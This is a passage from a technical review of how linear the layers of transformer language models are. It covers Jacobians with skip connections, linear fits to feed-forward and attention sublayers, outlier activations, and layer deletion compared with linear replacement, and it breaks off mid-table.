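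‖(I + Jᵤ)δ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Jᵤδ‖² + 2δᵀJᵤδ

The last term can be positive, negative or zero. The three updates below act on two-dimensional vectors and have the same singular values, but the singular values of the full maps differ.

| Update | Singular values of Jᵤ | Eigenvalues of J | Singular values of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half the input | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Removes half the input | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
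| Adds half the input, turned by 90 degrees | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 ± 0.5i | 1.12, 1.12 |

Recovering the update's singular values from a published list of the block's singular values is therefore impossible without the matrix itself.

The skip connection also changes which directions a Jacobian stretches most. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 leading input directions and the 64 leading output directions, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix. For the full Jacobian of Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap rose from about 0.04 near the first layer to 0.70 near the last. After they subtracted the identity matrix, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

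Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the update is far from symmetric at every depth, which follows from their measurements. They also say that subtracting the identity rules out the copy as the reason for the rising symmetry, but their numbers support the opposite reading, that the copy is the reason. When Jᵤ is small, the directions J stretches most are determined by the term 2δᵀJᵤδ, which depends only on the symmetric part of Jᵤ. Adding the identity to a small, asymmetric matrix therefore produces nearly matching input and output directions. They themselves observe that the symmetry rises as the identity makes up more of the Jacobian.

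### Yoo's locally fitted maps

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) estimates local maps from data instead of derivatives. The study covers DistilGPT2, four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which process text without attention. For each layer, it uses about 17,000 pairs of token vectors from before and after the layer.

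For each token, Yoo found the 64 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the token's own and fitted a map from their inputs to their outputs. The maps included matrices of rank 64 or less, rotations, matrices that only rescale coordinates, and small neural networks. These are per-token maps, so they cannot use the other tokens' vectors. The neighbours also come from different contexts, which can change their outputs. A Jacobian computed with the context held fixed would exclude this effect.

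Yoo's relative error, which scores the full map, is the length of the fit error divided by the length of the layer's output. The table lists it for linear maps and small networks, along with the rank correlation between a token's error and the change in the model's predictions when the fitted vector replaces the real one.

| Group | Error, linear | Correlation, linear | Error, network | Correlation, network |
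|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| High error | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

An overall error of 0.41 is large. Liu and colleagues' angles imply that copying the input would leave an error of about 0.45 in the middle layers of Pythia-410m, so the fitted maps may do little better than copying. But the error reflects the fitting method as well as nonlinearity, because a matrix of rank 64 cannot copy every vector with 512 or more coordinates. With only 64 neighbours, the standard least-squares solution also discards any part of the token's vector that is not a combination of the neighbours' vectors. If that part had 40% of the vector's length, a layer that only copied its input would get an error of 0.40. Fitting the layer's update and then adding the input back would remove this problem.

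The paper does not specify whether a token is among its own 64 neighbours. If it were, its error would be zero, because with so many coordinates a rank-64 matrix can fit all 64 pairs exactly. The errors in the table are far from zero, which suggests that Yoo left the token out, at least for these results.

Yoo's alignment measure excludes the copy by comparing the true update with the predicted one, which is the map's output minus the input. The cosine between them is close to 1. The fit error often points more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update. Yoo infers that per-token maps capture the dominant direction of each update and that the fit error is a distinct component.

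These results are hard to reconcile with an average error of 0.41. If an update is half as long as the output, an error of that size is 82% as long as the update. If the error also lies at 60 to 90 degrees to the predicted update, the alignment would be only 0.57 to 0.70. The near-perfect alignment may come from layers with much smaller errors or much larger updates. It would also appear, regardless of what the layer did, if tokens were used to fit their own maps in that part of the analysis. Repeating that part on tokens left out of the fit would settle the question.

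With rank-64 maps, the correlation with output change averaged 0.80 to 0.91 across the Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in the two Mamba models, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo takes the high correlations as evidence that the maps miss most of the computation that matters for the model's behaviour. A simpler explanation is that larger errors of almost any kind disturb the output more. Adding random errors of the same sizes would show how much of the correlation comes from error size alone.

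Error size is also a poor guide when comparing different types of map. The small networks had a slightly larger overall error than the linear maps (0.43 versus 0.41) but changed the model's predictions only about half as much.

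## The update scored on its own: feed-forward and attention sublayers

A feed-forward sublayer is the easiest part of a block to score without the copied input, because its output exists as a separate vector before the skip connection adds the stream back, and a per-token map has access to everything the sublayer uses. Whipp scored 36 of these sublayers and found that some were almost perfectly linear and others were mostly nonlinear. Attention is harder to score because it also uses other tokens, and a linear map without access to them may fail for that reason alone.

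### Linear fits to 36 feed-forward sublayers

Whipp ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, three small models with 12 blocks each and 768 numbers per vector. For each block, Whipp recorded the feed-forward sublayer's input and output for about 15,000 tokens and fitted the affine map that best predicts the output from the input. The table gives the R² on the 20% of tokens held out of the fit, with blocks numbered from 0.

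| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

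Linearity changes with depth differently in each model. GPT-2 is least linear in blocks 5 to 9, Pythia becomes steadily more linear from block 6 onwards, and llama-160m has high scores only in blocks 0, 3 and 11.

Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a sublayer is. The spread within each model supports this, since all of a model's feed-forward sublayers have the same design. The contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia, which Whipp emphasises, is weaker evidence because their architectures differ. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward sublayer in parallel on the same stream, whereas GPT-2 runs one after the other, although both have the same width and use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, suggests that this difference, along with a different way of encoding token positions, is the likely reason why linear replacements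 harm Pythia models more. Training one architecture several times from different random weights would show how much of a model's profile comes from its design.

### Normalisation lies outside these scores

Whipp recorded the input to the module that contains the weight matrices and the activation function. In GPT-2, this module receives the stream after layer normalisation, as the block equations in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) show. Balogh gives the same order and also fits linear maps from the normalised vectors. The scores in the table therefore measure how linear the feed-forward computation is in LN(x + a), or in LN(x) for Pythia's parallel design, and exclude the nonlinearity of the normalisation.

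A fit from the unnormalised stream would usually score lower. Suppose a sublayer is exactly linear in the normalised vector, and the lengths of the tokens' vectors vary independently of their directions. If c is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, the best linear map from the unnormalised vectors has an R² of 1/(1 + c²). That is 0.96 if the lengths vary by 20%, and 0.80 if they vary by 50%. Fitting the same sublayer from both versions of its input would show how much normalisation contributes, but Whipp reports a fit from only one.

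### Why a trained sublayer can be far from linear

For normally distributed inputs, the best linear map has an exact formula. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, start from the covariance between a hidden unit's output and the input vector x. If z is the weighted sum that the unit receives and σ is its activation function, then

Cov(σ(z), x) = E[σ′(z)] · Cov(z, x)

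where σ′ is the slope of σ and E stands for the average over inputs. The best linear map thus keeps both weight matrices and replaces each activation function with multiplication by its average slope:

A = W₁ · diag(E[σ′(z)]) · W₂

The same approach gives the linear share of a single unit's variance, which depends heavily on how often the unit is active. The values below are for ReLU when z has variance 1.

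| Mean of z | Tokens on which the unit is active | Linear share of its variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.73 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.37 |
| −2 | 2% | 0.09 |

A wide layer with random weights is expected to score 0.73. GPT-2's blocks 5 to 9 score between 0.22 and 0.40, so training seems to have made them much less linear than a random layer. Units that respond to only a small fraction of tokens would have this effect, but Whipp did not measure how often the units are active, so this is only a possible explanation.

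Belrose and Rigg applied their method to a network with one hidden layer that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The share of variance that the linear map left unexplained fell slightly in the first few hundred training steps, rose sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. Razzhigaev and colleagues also saw linearity fall during the pretraining of language models, but their full-map scores could have fallen because the updates grew. The digit network has no skip connection, so the rise in unexplained variance means the computation itself became less linear. Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work.

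### One direction can carry the whole score

Scores can still be inflated when the skip connection is left out. GPT-2's block 2 has the highest score in the survey, 0.996, but when Whipp scored each of its 768 output coordinates separately, the median R² was 0.16.

Whipp also measured the effective rank of each fit, which is the smallest rank at which a linear map reaches 90% of the full fit's R². Block 2 has an effective rank of 1, so a single output direction accounts for at least 90% of its score. Other sublayers with high scores are linear in most of their coordinates.

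| Sublayer | Overall R² | Median R² per coordinate | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2 block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Pythia block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2 block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |

Pythia's block 11 is linear nearly everywhere, with a median R² of 0.90 across coordinates, even though a few directions hold most of the variance. Whipp nevertheless groups it with the sublayers whose score comes from a few outlier directions.

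Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a formula for this kind of inflation. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's vectors from a small number of learned features, but the formula applies to any fit. If one direction holds a share w of the variance, then

1 − R² = w · (1 − R² in that direction) + (1 − w) · (1 − R² elsewhere)

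If the dominant direction holds a share w of the total variance and the fit there is nearly perfect, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

For GPT-2's block 2, the unexplained share is 0.004 overall and 0.84 in the median coordinate. If the median coordinate is typical of the rest, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.5% of the update's variance. A coordinate with a hundred times the variance of each of the others would account for only 12%, so the dominant direction in block 2 must have a far larger variance than that.

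Counting every token equally gives a different ranking from R². With about 30,000 tokens, the linear fit to GPT-2's block 1 had an R² of 0.95, and the fit to block 10 had 0.74. Yet the average cosine similarity between predicted and true outputs was 0.65 in block 1 and 0.85 in block 10. (The cosine includes the constant part of the output, which may flatter block 10.)

### Quadratic outliers that look linear

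In bigger models, outliers this large are known to arise when an early sublayer writes enormous values into a few coordinates of the residual stream for a few tokens, often the first in a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B these values appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the feed-forward network of one layer as their main source.

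*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write them, the skip connections carry them through the middle of the network, and a few late sublayers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward sublayers that do this act almost quadratically on the affected tokens. A gated unit multiplies two quantities, and here both measure how far the token's vector extends in the same direction, so the output grows with the square of that distance.

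A linear fit to a quadratic operation can have an R² near 1 if the inputs fall into two groups. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a value near 0 in the critical direction and outlier tokens have a value near 10. Their squares are near 0 and 100, so a straight line fits both groups. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes inputs of this kind in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Given five random tokens, the model produced an outlier only for the first, whose input to the feed-forward network had a value of 8.8 in one coordinate and values below 2 in all the others. A linear map can predict such an outlier from one coordinate, but it would be inaccurate for a token whose value is halfway between the groups.

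This may be what happens in Whipp's models. The sublayers that Whipp lists as high-scoring but dominated by a few directions are in blocks 1 and 2 of GPT-2 and blocks 3 and 11 of both other models. Those are mostly early and final positions, where Sun and colleagues found sublayers writing and cancelling outliers. Rescoring the fits without the outlier tokens would test this idea.

Outliers also inflate full-map scores, and in more layers. Delisle and Tan measured the share of the stream's variance along its largest direction at the middle block of ten models. It was 0.970 in GPT-2, 0.934 in Pythia-160M and 0.700 in Gemma-2-9B. A matrix that copied only this direction in GPT-2 would have a full-map score of about 0.97, as long as the block left the direction unchanged. Subtracting the input removes this effect wherever a block passes the outlier on unchanged. But where a block writes or cancels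 the outlier, the outlier is part of the update and inflates the update score too.

Leaving out first tokens helps in only some models. It cut the largest direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It is therefore safer to take a median over coordinates, or to score everything outside the largest direction separately.

### When gradient descent stops too early

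Outliers can also make a sublayer look less linear than it is if the researcher trains the linear map step by step instead of solving for it exactly. A sublayer in block 1 of GPT-2 scored 0.25 after 3,000 training steps but 0.95 with the exact solution.

The cause is the uneven variance of the inputs. Gradient descent reduces the error separately along each principal direction of the input. After t steps, the fraction of the error that remains in a direction with variance λ is

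(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

where η is the step size. The direction with the largest variance limits η, because a larger step would overshoot there. If η is 1/λ for that direction, then after 3,000 steps a direction with a thousandth of its variance still has 5% of its error, and one with a ten-thousandth has 74%. In GPT-2, the largest variance is about 30 million times the smallest. Whipp estimates that the linear layer would have needed some 50,000 steps.

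A baseline that hasn't finished training is especially misleading in a comparison. Whipp trained a second layer on the same data, this one adding products of input features to the linear map. Its structure let it converge within about 3,000 steps. Stopping both layers at that point would have suggested that multiplication explains 70% of the sublayer's variance. Compared with the exact linear solution, the products added only 0.002.

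### Is the rest of the computation multiplicative?

Whipp used the same kind of layer to examine what the linear maps miss, fixing the linear part at its exact solution and using 16 products, each of two linear functions of the input, to predict the remaining error. The median gain in R² across the 36 sublayers was below 0.01. The largest gains were 0.126 in Pythia's block 2 and 0.078 in llama's block 1. The gain did not correlate with how much the linear map had left unexplained (r = 0.004). Whipp infers that the missing part is not a simple product of features, and is probably of higher order or spread over many units.

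The second possibility deserves more weight, because 16 products are very few for a sublayer with 3,072 hidden units. In a GELU layer with random weights whose units each receive a standard normal input, about 72% of the variance is linear and another 26% is quadratic, so the nonlinear part consists almost entirely of products. But each hidden unit contributes a different square, so 16 products could reproduce the squares of only about 16 units, which would raise R² by roughly 0.001. Products chosen to fit the data would do somewhat better, but the gain could easily stay below 0.01. Whipp's result therefore rules out a few dominant products in most sublayers, but the remainder could still be quadratic.

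A full quadratic has a term for every pair of inputs. Belrose and Rigg found that a quadratic of this kind explained over 95% of the variance in their digit network's outputs, but it takes far more computation to fit because 768 inputs form about 295,000 pairs.

Adding a hidden layer did not help much either. Whipp fitted a small network with a hidden GELU layer and twice as many parameters as the linear map. In llama's block 1, this raised R² from 0.40 to 0.48, leaving more than half of the variance unexplained. Adding products to the network made almost no difference.

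### How stable the scores are

The profiles hardly differed across three sources of English prose. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the scores of each model's 12 blocks correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those from Wikipedia. R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.20 at most. Code or other languages could give different profiles.

Individual scores are less certain than the profiles. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey and 0.74 with twice as many tokens, and Whipp attributes the difference to sampling. When Whipp divided the data into five parts and held out each in turn, the same block averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.06. That spread is too small to account for the other two scores. Most blocks varied less between the parts, by 0.024 on average.

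Whipp also tested two sublayers of a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, and obtained R² values of 0.04 to 0.07. The median R² across coordinates was −0.02 in the early sublayer and −0.21 in the deep one, both worse than predicting the mean.

Overfitting could explain part of this. If the inputs are normally distributed, least squares with d input coordinates and n fitting tokens multiplies the unexplained share on new tokens by about 1 + d/(n − d − 1). For the small models, with 768 coordinates and about 12,000 fitting tokens, the factor is 1.07. TinyLlama's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so the same number of tokens would give a factor of 1.21, and a coordinate with no linear part would score −0.21. Correcting for this factor would bring the overall scores to about 0.2. The two sublayers would still be mostly nonlinear, but less extreme than the published numbers suggest. Whipp treats those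 numbers as only a rough indication.

### Good fits can still damage the model

To test whether a high R² makes a linear map a good substitute, Whipp put each map into its model in place of the sublayer and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity reflects how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Before the replacements, perplexity was about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m.

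| Sublayer replaced | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama block 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

In llama-160m, replacing block 0 did four times as much damage as replacing block 1, although block 0 had a far better linear fit. Whipp suggests that the rest of the network is sensitive to small errors made early on. The results with added products support this. For block 0, adding products raised R² by just 0.002 but cut the rise in perplexity from 76 to 43. For block 3, it cut the rise from 40 to 12.

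Part of the mismatch arises because the damage depends on the size of the update, while the update's R² does not. At block 0, the stream contains little besides the token embeddings, so the update may be large enough for a 4% error to matter. The full-map score is more relevant here because it depends on the update's size, although outlier directions can distort both scores.

The perplexity figures vary between studies, though Balogh and Whipp both used Wikipedia text. When Balogh replaced the feed-forward sublayer in block 2 of Pythia-160M, perplexity rose by about 53 points (118% from a baseline of 45), close to Whipp's 56. For block 0, Balogh found a rise of only 8 points (17%), compared with Whipp's 52.

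Whipp also trained each replacement for 200 more steps on Wikipedia text, which can make linear maps look better than the sublayers they replace. After this training, GPT-2 with a linear map in block 1 had a perplexity 6.9 points below the original model's. But training the original sublayer the same way lowered perplexity by 20.7 points. Most of the improvement came from training on text like the test set, and the linear map gained less from it.

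### Attention and missing inputs

For a feed-forward sublayer, a low R² on enough tokens means nonlinearity, because the sublayer has no other input. An attention sublayer does. For one attention head, the output at token t is

a(t) = Σₛ w(t, s) · x̃(s) · V

where x̃(s) is the normalised vector of token s, V is a fixed matrix, and the weights w(t, s) come from softmax. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the two steps as a similarity measure followed by a linear sum. A per-token map can use only x(t), so it would fail to predict most of this sum even if the weights never changed.

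Suppose that each token is a single number with variance 1, independent of the others, and that a block adds a tenth of the previous token to the current one:

u(t) = 0.1 · x(t−1)

This operation is exactly linear in the sequence. But x(t) gives no information about x(t−1), so the best per-token map for the update predicts zero, and the update score is 0. The full output has a variance of 1.01, and its best per-token map leaves 0.01 of that unexplained, so the full-map score is 0.990. The quadratic update 0.1h from the earlier one-number examples has the same two scores, and only a fit that includes the previous token can distinguish the two updates.

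| Update | R²(Y), per token | R²(U), per token | R²(U) with the previous token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 · x(t−1) | 0.990 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 · h(x(t)) | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |

More realistic cases fall in between. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.5, the per-token update score in the first row rises to 0.25. If a head averages m independent tokens equally, including the current one, its per-token score is 1/m. A head that always takes the plain average of ten such tokens therefore scores 0.1, although it is perfectly linear.

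Scores for whole blocks are ambiguous in the same way. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity dropped when they subtracted the input from the output, but their per-token fits could not use the other tokens' vectors. Some of the drop may therefore reflect missing inputs rather than nonlinear processing. The same applies to Yoo's local fits.

### Separating nonlinearity from missing inputs

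Fitting each sublayer separately, from its own input, confines the hidden influence of other tokens to the attention fit. In GPT-2, the feed-forward sublayer receives x + a, where a is the attention output, so a fit from the block's input x alone would miss what other tokens contribute through a. This difficulty does not arise in Pythia, where both sublayers receive x.

To score attention, a researcher can add the vectors of other tokens as predictors, but this requires a lot of data. In a model the size of GPT-2, the current token and the nine before it give 7,680 predictors, and keeping the overfitting factor below 1.05 would take about 160,000 tokens. Such a fit also finds only patterns at fixed distances. If a head attends to the last mention of a name, wherever it occurred, the fit will fail to predict most of the head's output, and the low score will correctly indicate that the head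 is not linear.

A more direct test of whether the attention weights' dependence on the input matters is to replace the weights with their averages over many texts, computed separately for each pair of positions. The fit can then score below 1, whereas with the weights the model computed for each text it would always score 1, because the output is exactly linear given those weights.

For example, suppose a head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, depending on the current token, and nothing else it attends to contributes. If the tokens are independent, as before, the three possible fits score as follows.

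| What the fit can use | R²(U) |
|---|---|
| The current token only | 0 |
| The previous token with its average weight of 0.5 | 0.61 |
| The previous token with its actual weights | 1 |

The per-token map captures none of the update's variance. It misses 61% because it lacks some of the input, and the remaining 39% because that part is nonlinear, since it comes from weights that change with the input.

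Some heads would gain almost nothing from extra predictors. Sun and colleagues report that many heads put much of their attention on a few tokens, such as the first one, whose vectors are almost the same in every text. A nearly constant vector can't improve a regression because the intercept already accounts for it. If a head attends mainly to such a token, its output varies only because the softmax weight varies, so a low score would mostly reflect genuine nonlinearity.

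The first position in a text is a useful check on the software. A token there can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each head's output is exactly linear in the normalised vector. With enough different first tokens, a correct program must give an R² of 1.

No study of a language model seems to have published attention scores for all three fits. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) fit per-token maps to the attention output alone. But they rank the layers by a bound calculated after adding the input back, so the copied input affects which layers they choose.

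## Replacing a layer with a linear map or deleting it

High full-map scores could still be useful, even though copying raises them. Later layers receive the whole stream, including the copied input, so an error that is small relative to the stream might do no harm, even if the linear map predicts none of the update.

Deleting the block is the natural control for this argument because it leaves only the skip connection. If the model works as well with the block deleted as with a fitted linear map in its place, the map contributed nothing useful, however high its score.

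### What the scores predict

Deleting a layer leaves its whole update as error, while replacing it with a linear map leaves only the fit error. If the update has mean zero, the update score is therefore the share of the deletion error that the linear map removes. The full-map score depends on the size of the remaining error relative to the output, as these invented blocks show.

| Relative update size r | Update score | Error after deletion | Error after replacement | Full-map score |
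|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.975 |

A higher full-map score does not mean that a linear map improves more on deletion. Replacing a block that scores 0.990 with a linear map can work no better than deleting it, while for a block that scores 0.975, the linear map can remove nine tenths of the large error caused by deleting it.

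A layer's updates rarely have mean zero. Deleting the layer discards the average update, but an affine map keeps it as a constant, so some of the benefit of replacement may come from that constant. Adding only the average update to every token, without a matrix, would show how much of the benefit the constant provides.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) argues that deletion should work where a block's output is close to its input. It also predicts that deleting an early layer does more damage than deleting a late one, because more layers then receive a changed input.

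### Long jumps in GPT-2 and BERT

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of skipping many blocks at once. One applied a fitted linear map, and the other, the baseline, passed the earlier vector on unchanged, which is equivalent to deleting the blocks. They fitted a matrix from each layer to every later layer, using one random token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, and tested the matrices on 3,000 other sentences. They computed R² for each coordinate and averaged the values with equal weight, so a single outlier coordinate could not dominate.

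The fitted maps scored higher than copying throughout GPT-2 and BERT. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers, and Yom Din and colleagues took this as a sign that every block changes the vectors substantially. But BERT's post-norm blocks also rescale the vector carried by the skip connection, so copying can predict poorly even if the sublayers add little.

The maps also gave better predictions than copying. In a 48-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues sent the mapped vector straight to the output step and checked whether its top-ranked word matched the full model's. Up to layer 44, the fitted map's agreement rate was over 20 percentage points higher than the copied vector's, so the matrices capture something besides copying. However, the updates of many blocks add up over a long jump, which gives a matrix much more room to improve on copying than it has between neighbouring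 layers.

Yom Din and colleagues also replaced one type of sublayer at a time in a 24-layer GPT-2, in all blocks after a chosen layer, keeping the skip connections. Linear maps did the least damage when they replaced attention. This is surprising because each map acts on one token at a time, so no information could pass between tokens after that layer. They suggest that late attention may matter only in delicate cases. If so, deleting it might have worked too, but they did not test deleting single sublayers.

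### Deleting the most linear layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted layers in order of their linearity score, starting with the most linear. They report that removing a few did little harm, but the small size of those layers' updates could alone explain this. Deleting layers in order of relative update size instead, smallest first, would show whether the linearity score helps in choosing which layers to remove.

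They then replaced the deleted layers with linear maps trained to imitate the original layers' outputs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less than with deletion alone, although the fitting and training text was simple stories. But as they describe the comparison, only the linear maps received extra training, so it does not isolate the value of the linear fit.

### Neural Block Linearization

Erdogan and colleagues compared the two treatments more directly. Their method, Neural Block Linearization, replaces an attention sublayer with an affine map fitted by least squares to predict the sublayer's output from its input, and keeps the skip connection. It needs 256 text samples and no training.

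To choose which sublayers to replace, they use canonical correlation analysis. This finds the direction in the input and the direction in the output that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i, the unexplained share of the output's variance is

1 − R² = Σ wᵢ(1 − ρᵢ²)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and depend on how the output's variance is distributed. The method ranks sublayers by an upper bound on this quantity, which replaces every weight with 1:

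1 − R² ≤ Σ (1 − ρᵢ²)

The bound is very loose. If ρᵢ² is 0.99 for each of 4,096 pairs, the true unexplained share is 0.01 and the bound is about 41. The unexplained share can't exceed 1 for a least-squares fit with a constant, so a bound of 41 is uninformative. The bound can still be used to rank sublayers, but it weights every direction equally, so thousands of low-variance directions can outweigh the few that hold most of the variance.

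The ranking also includes the copy of the input, because the algorithm adds the input back before computing the correlations. If a sublayer's update is a tenth the size of its input and unrelated to it, with variance spread evenly over all directions, each 1 − ρᵢ² is about 0.01. If another sublayer's update is as large as its input, perpendicular to it and 90% linear, the value is 0.05. The method would replace the first sublayer before the second, although a linear map explains none of the first sublayer's update.

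The results below are average accuracies on eight benchmarks, where guessing would score about 34. The intact Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both score 70.2, and the intact Llama-3.1-70B scores 76.0.

| Model | Parts changed | Deleted | Replaced with linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 attention sublayers | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 attention sublayers | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 attention sublayers | 52.9 | 58.8 |
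| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 attention sublayers | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 attention sublayers | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 whole blocks | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 whole blocks | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 whole blocks | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 attention sublayers | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 attention sublayers | 48.3 | 65.4 |

Deleting the first 8 of 32 attention sublayers works almost as well as replacing them with linear maps, so the small effect of replacing them is little evidence that they are linear. The maps help more when more sublayers are changed. Replacing 16 sublayers in Mistral-7B lowers accuracy by 11 points, about a third less than deleting them does.

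### Separating the maps from the choice of layers

DROP, the deletion method in this comparison, chooses layers by the cosine similarity between input and output, so some of the gap between deletion and replacement could come from choosing different layers. That is probably not the case for Mistral-7B, because the two rankings listed in the appendix select the same attention sublayers for set sizes of 4, 8, 12 and 16. However, when Erdogan and colleagues applied linear maps using the cosine ranking, they obtained 67.7 for 12 sublayers instead of 68.3, although the listed sets are identical. That difference is as large as the gap between deletion and replacement at 8 sublayers.

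The two sets of 16 attention sublayers in Llama-3.1-8B differ by one sublayer. The appendix gives an average score of 58.0 for linear maps on the cosine-selected set, but the eight task scores beside it average 62.5 and are identical to those for the other set. The maps account for 2.8 points of the 7.3-point gap if 58.0 is correct, and for all of it if 62.5 is correct.

The appendix compares the criteria only for attention, so the 19-point gap for eight whole blocks could partly reflect the choice of blocks. Deleting eight blocks from Llama-3.1-8B gave a lower score than deleting twelve, which suggests the result for eight was unusually bad. Erdogan and colleagues also do not test the average update without a matrix, so the contribution of the constant is unknown.

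Replacement compares less well with deletion on perplexity than on accuracy. With 8 attention sublayers changed, linear maps gave lower perplexity than deletion in three of four cases when the fitting and test texts came from the same source, but deletion did better in all four when the sources differed. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 7.48 on Wikipedia text after deletion and 9.57 with maps fitted to general web text. How well a linear map works can therefore depend on the text used to fit it.

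### One map for several deleted blocks

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) deletes a run of consecutive blocks and compensates by multiplying the feed-forward output of the last block before the deleted run by a single matrix T. The rest of the residual stream passes on unchanged. Setting T to the identity matrix gives plain deletion, so the least-squares T cannot have a larger squared error than deletion on the tokens used to fit it.

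Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced a quarter of Llama 2 7B with a linear map. The model kept 89.9% of its original average accuracy with a map fitted by least squares and 92.5% with one fitted for cosine similarity, so the map with the smallest squared error did not give the best accuracy. Deletion followed by retraining kept 90.3%. At higher compression, they found that linear maps were not enough and the model needed retraining.

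In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided having to choose layers in advance by searching exhaustively. They divided four models into two-layer groups and tested every set of up to six groups (up to four in the largest model), with and without this type of map. The table gives perplexities for sets of eight and twelve layers.

| Model and intact perplexity | Layers removed | Best set for deletion | Same set with maps | Best set for maps |
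|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 26.5 | 8 of 28 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 26.5 | 12 of 28 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 32.0 | 8 of 34 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 32.0 | 12 of 34 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 13.7 | 8 of 32 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 13.7 | 12 of 32 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, 15.0 | 8 of 40 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

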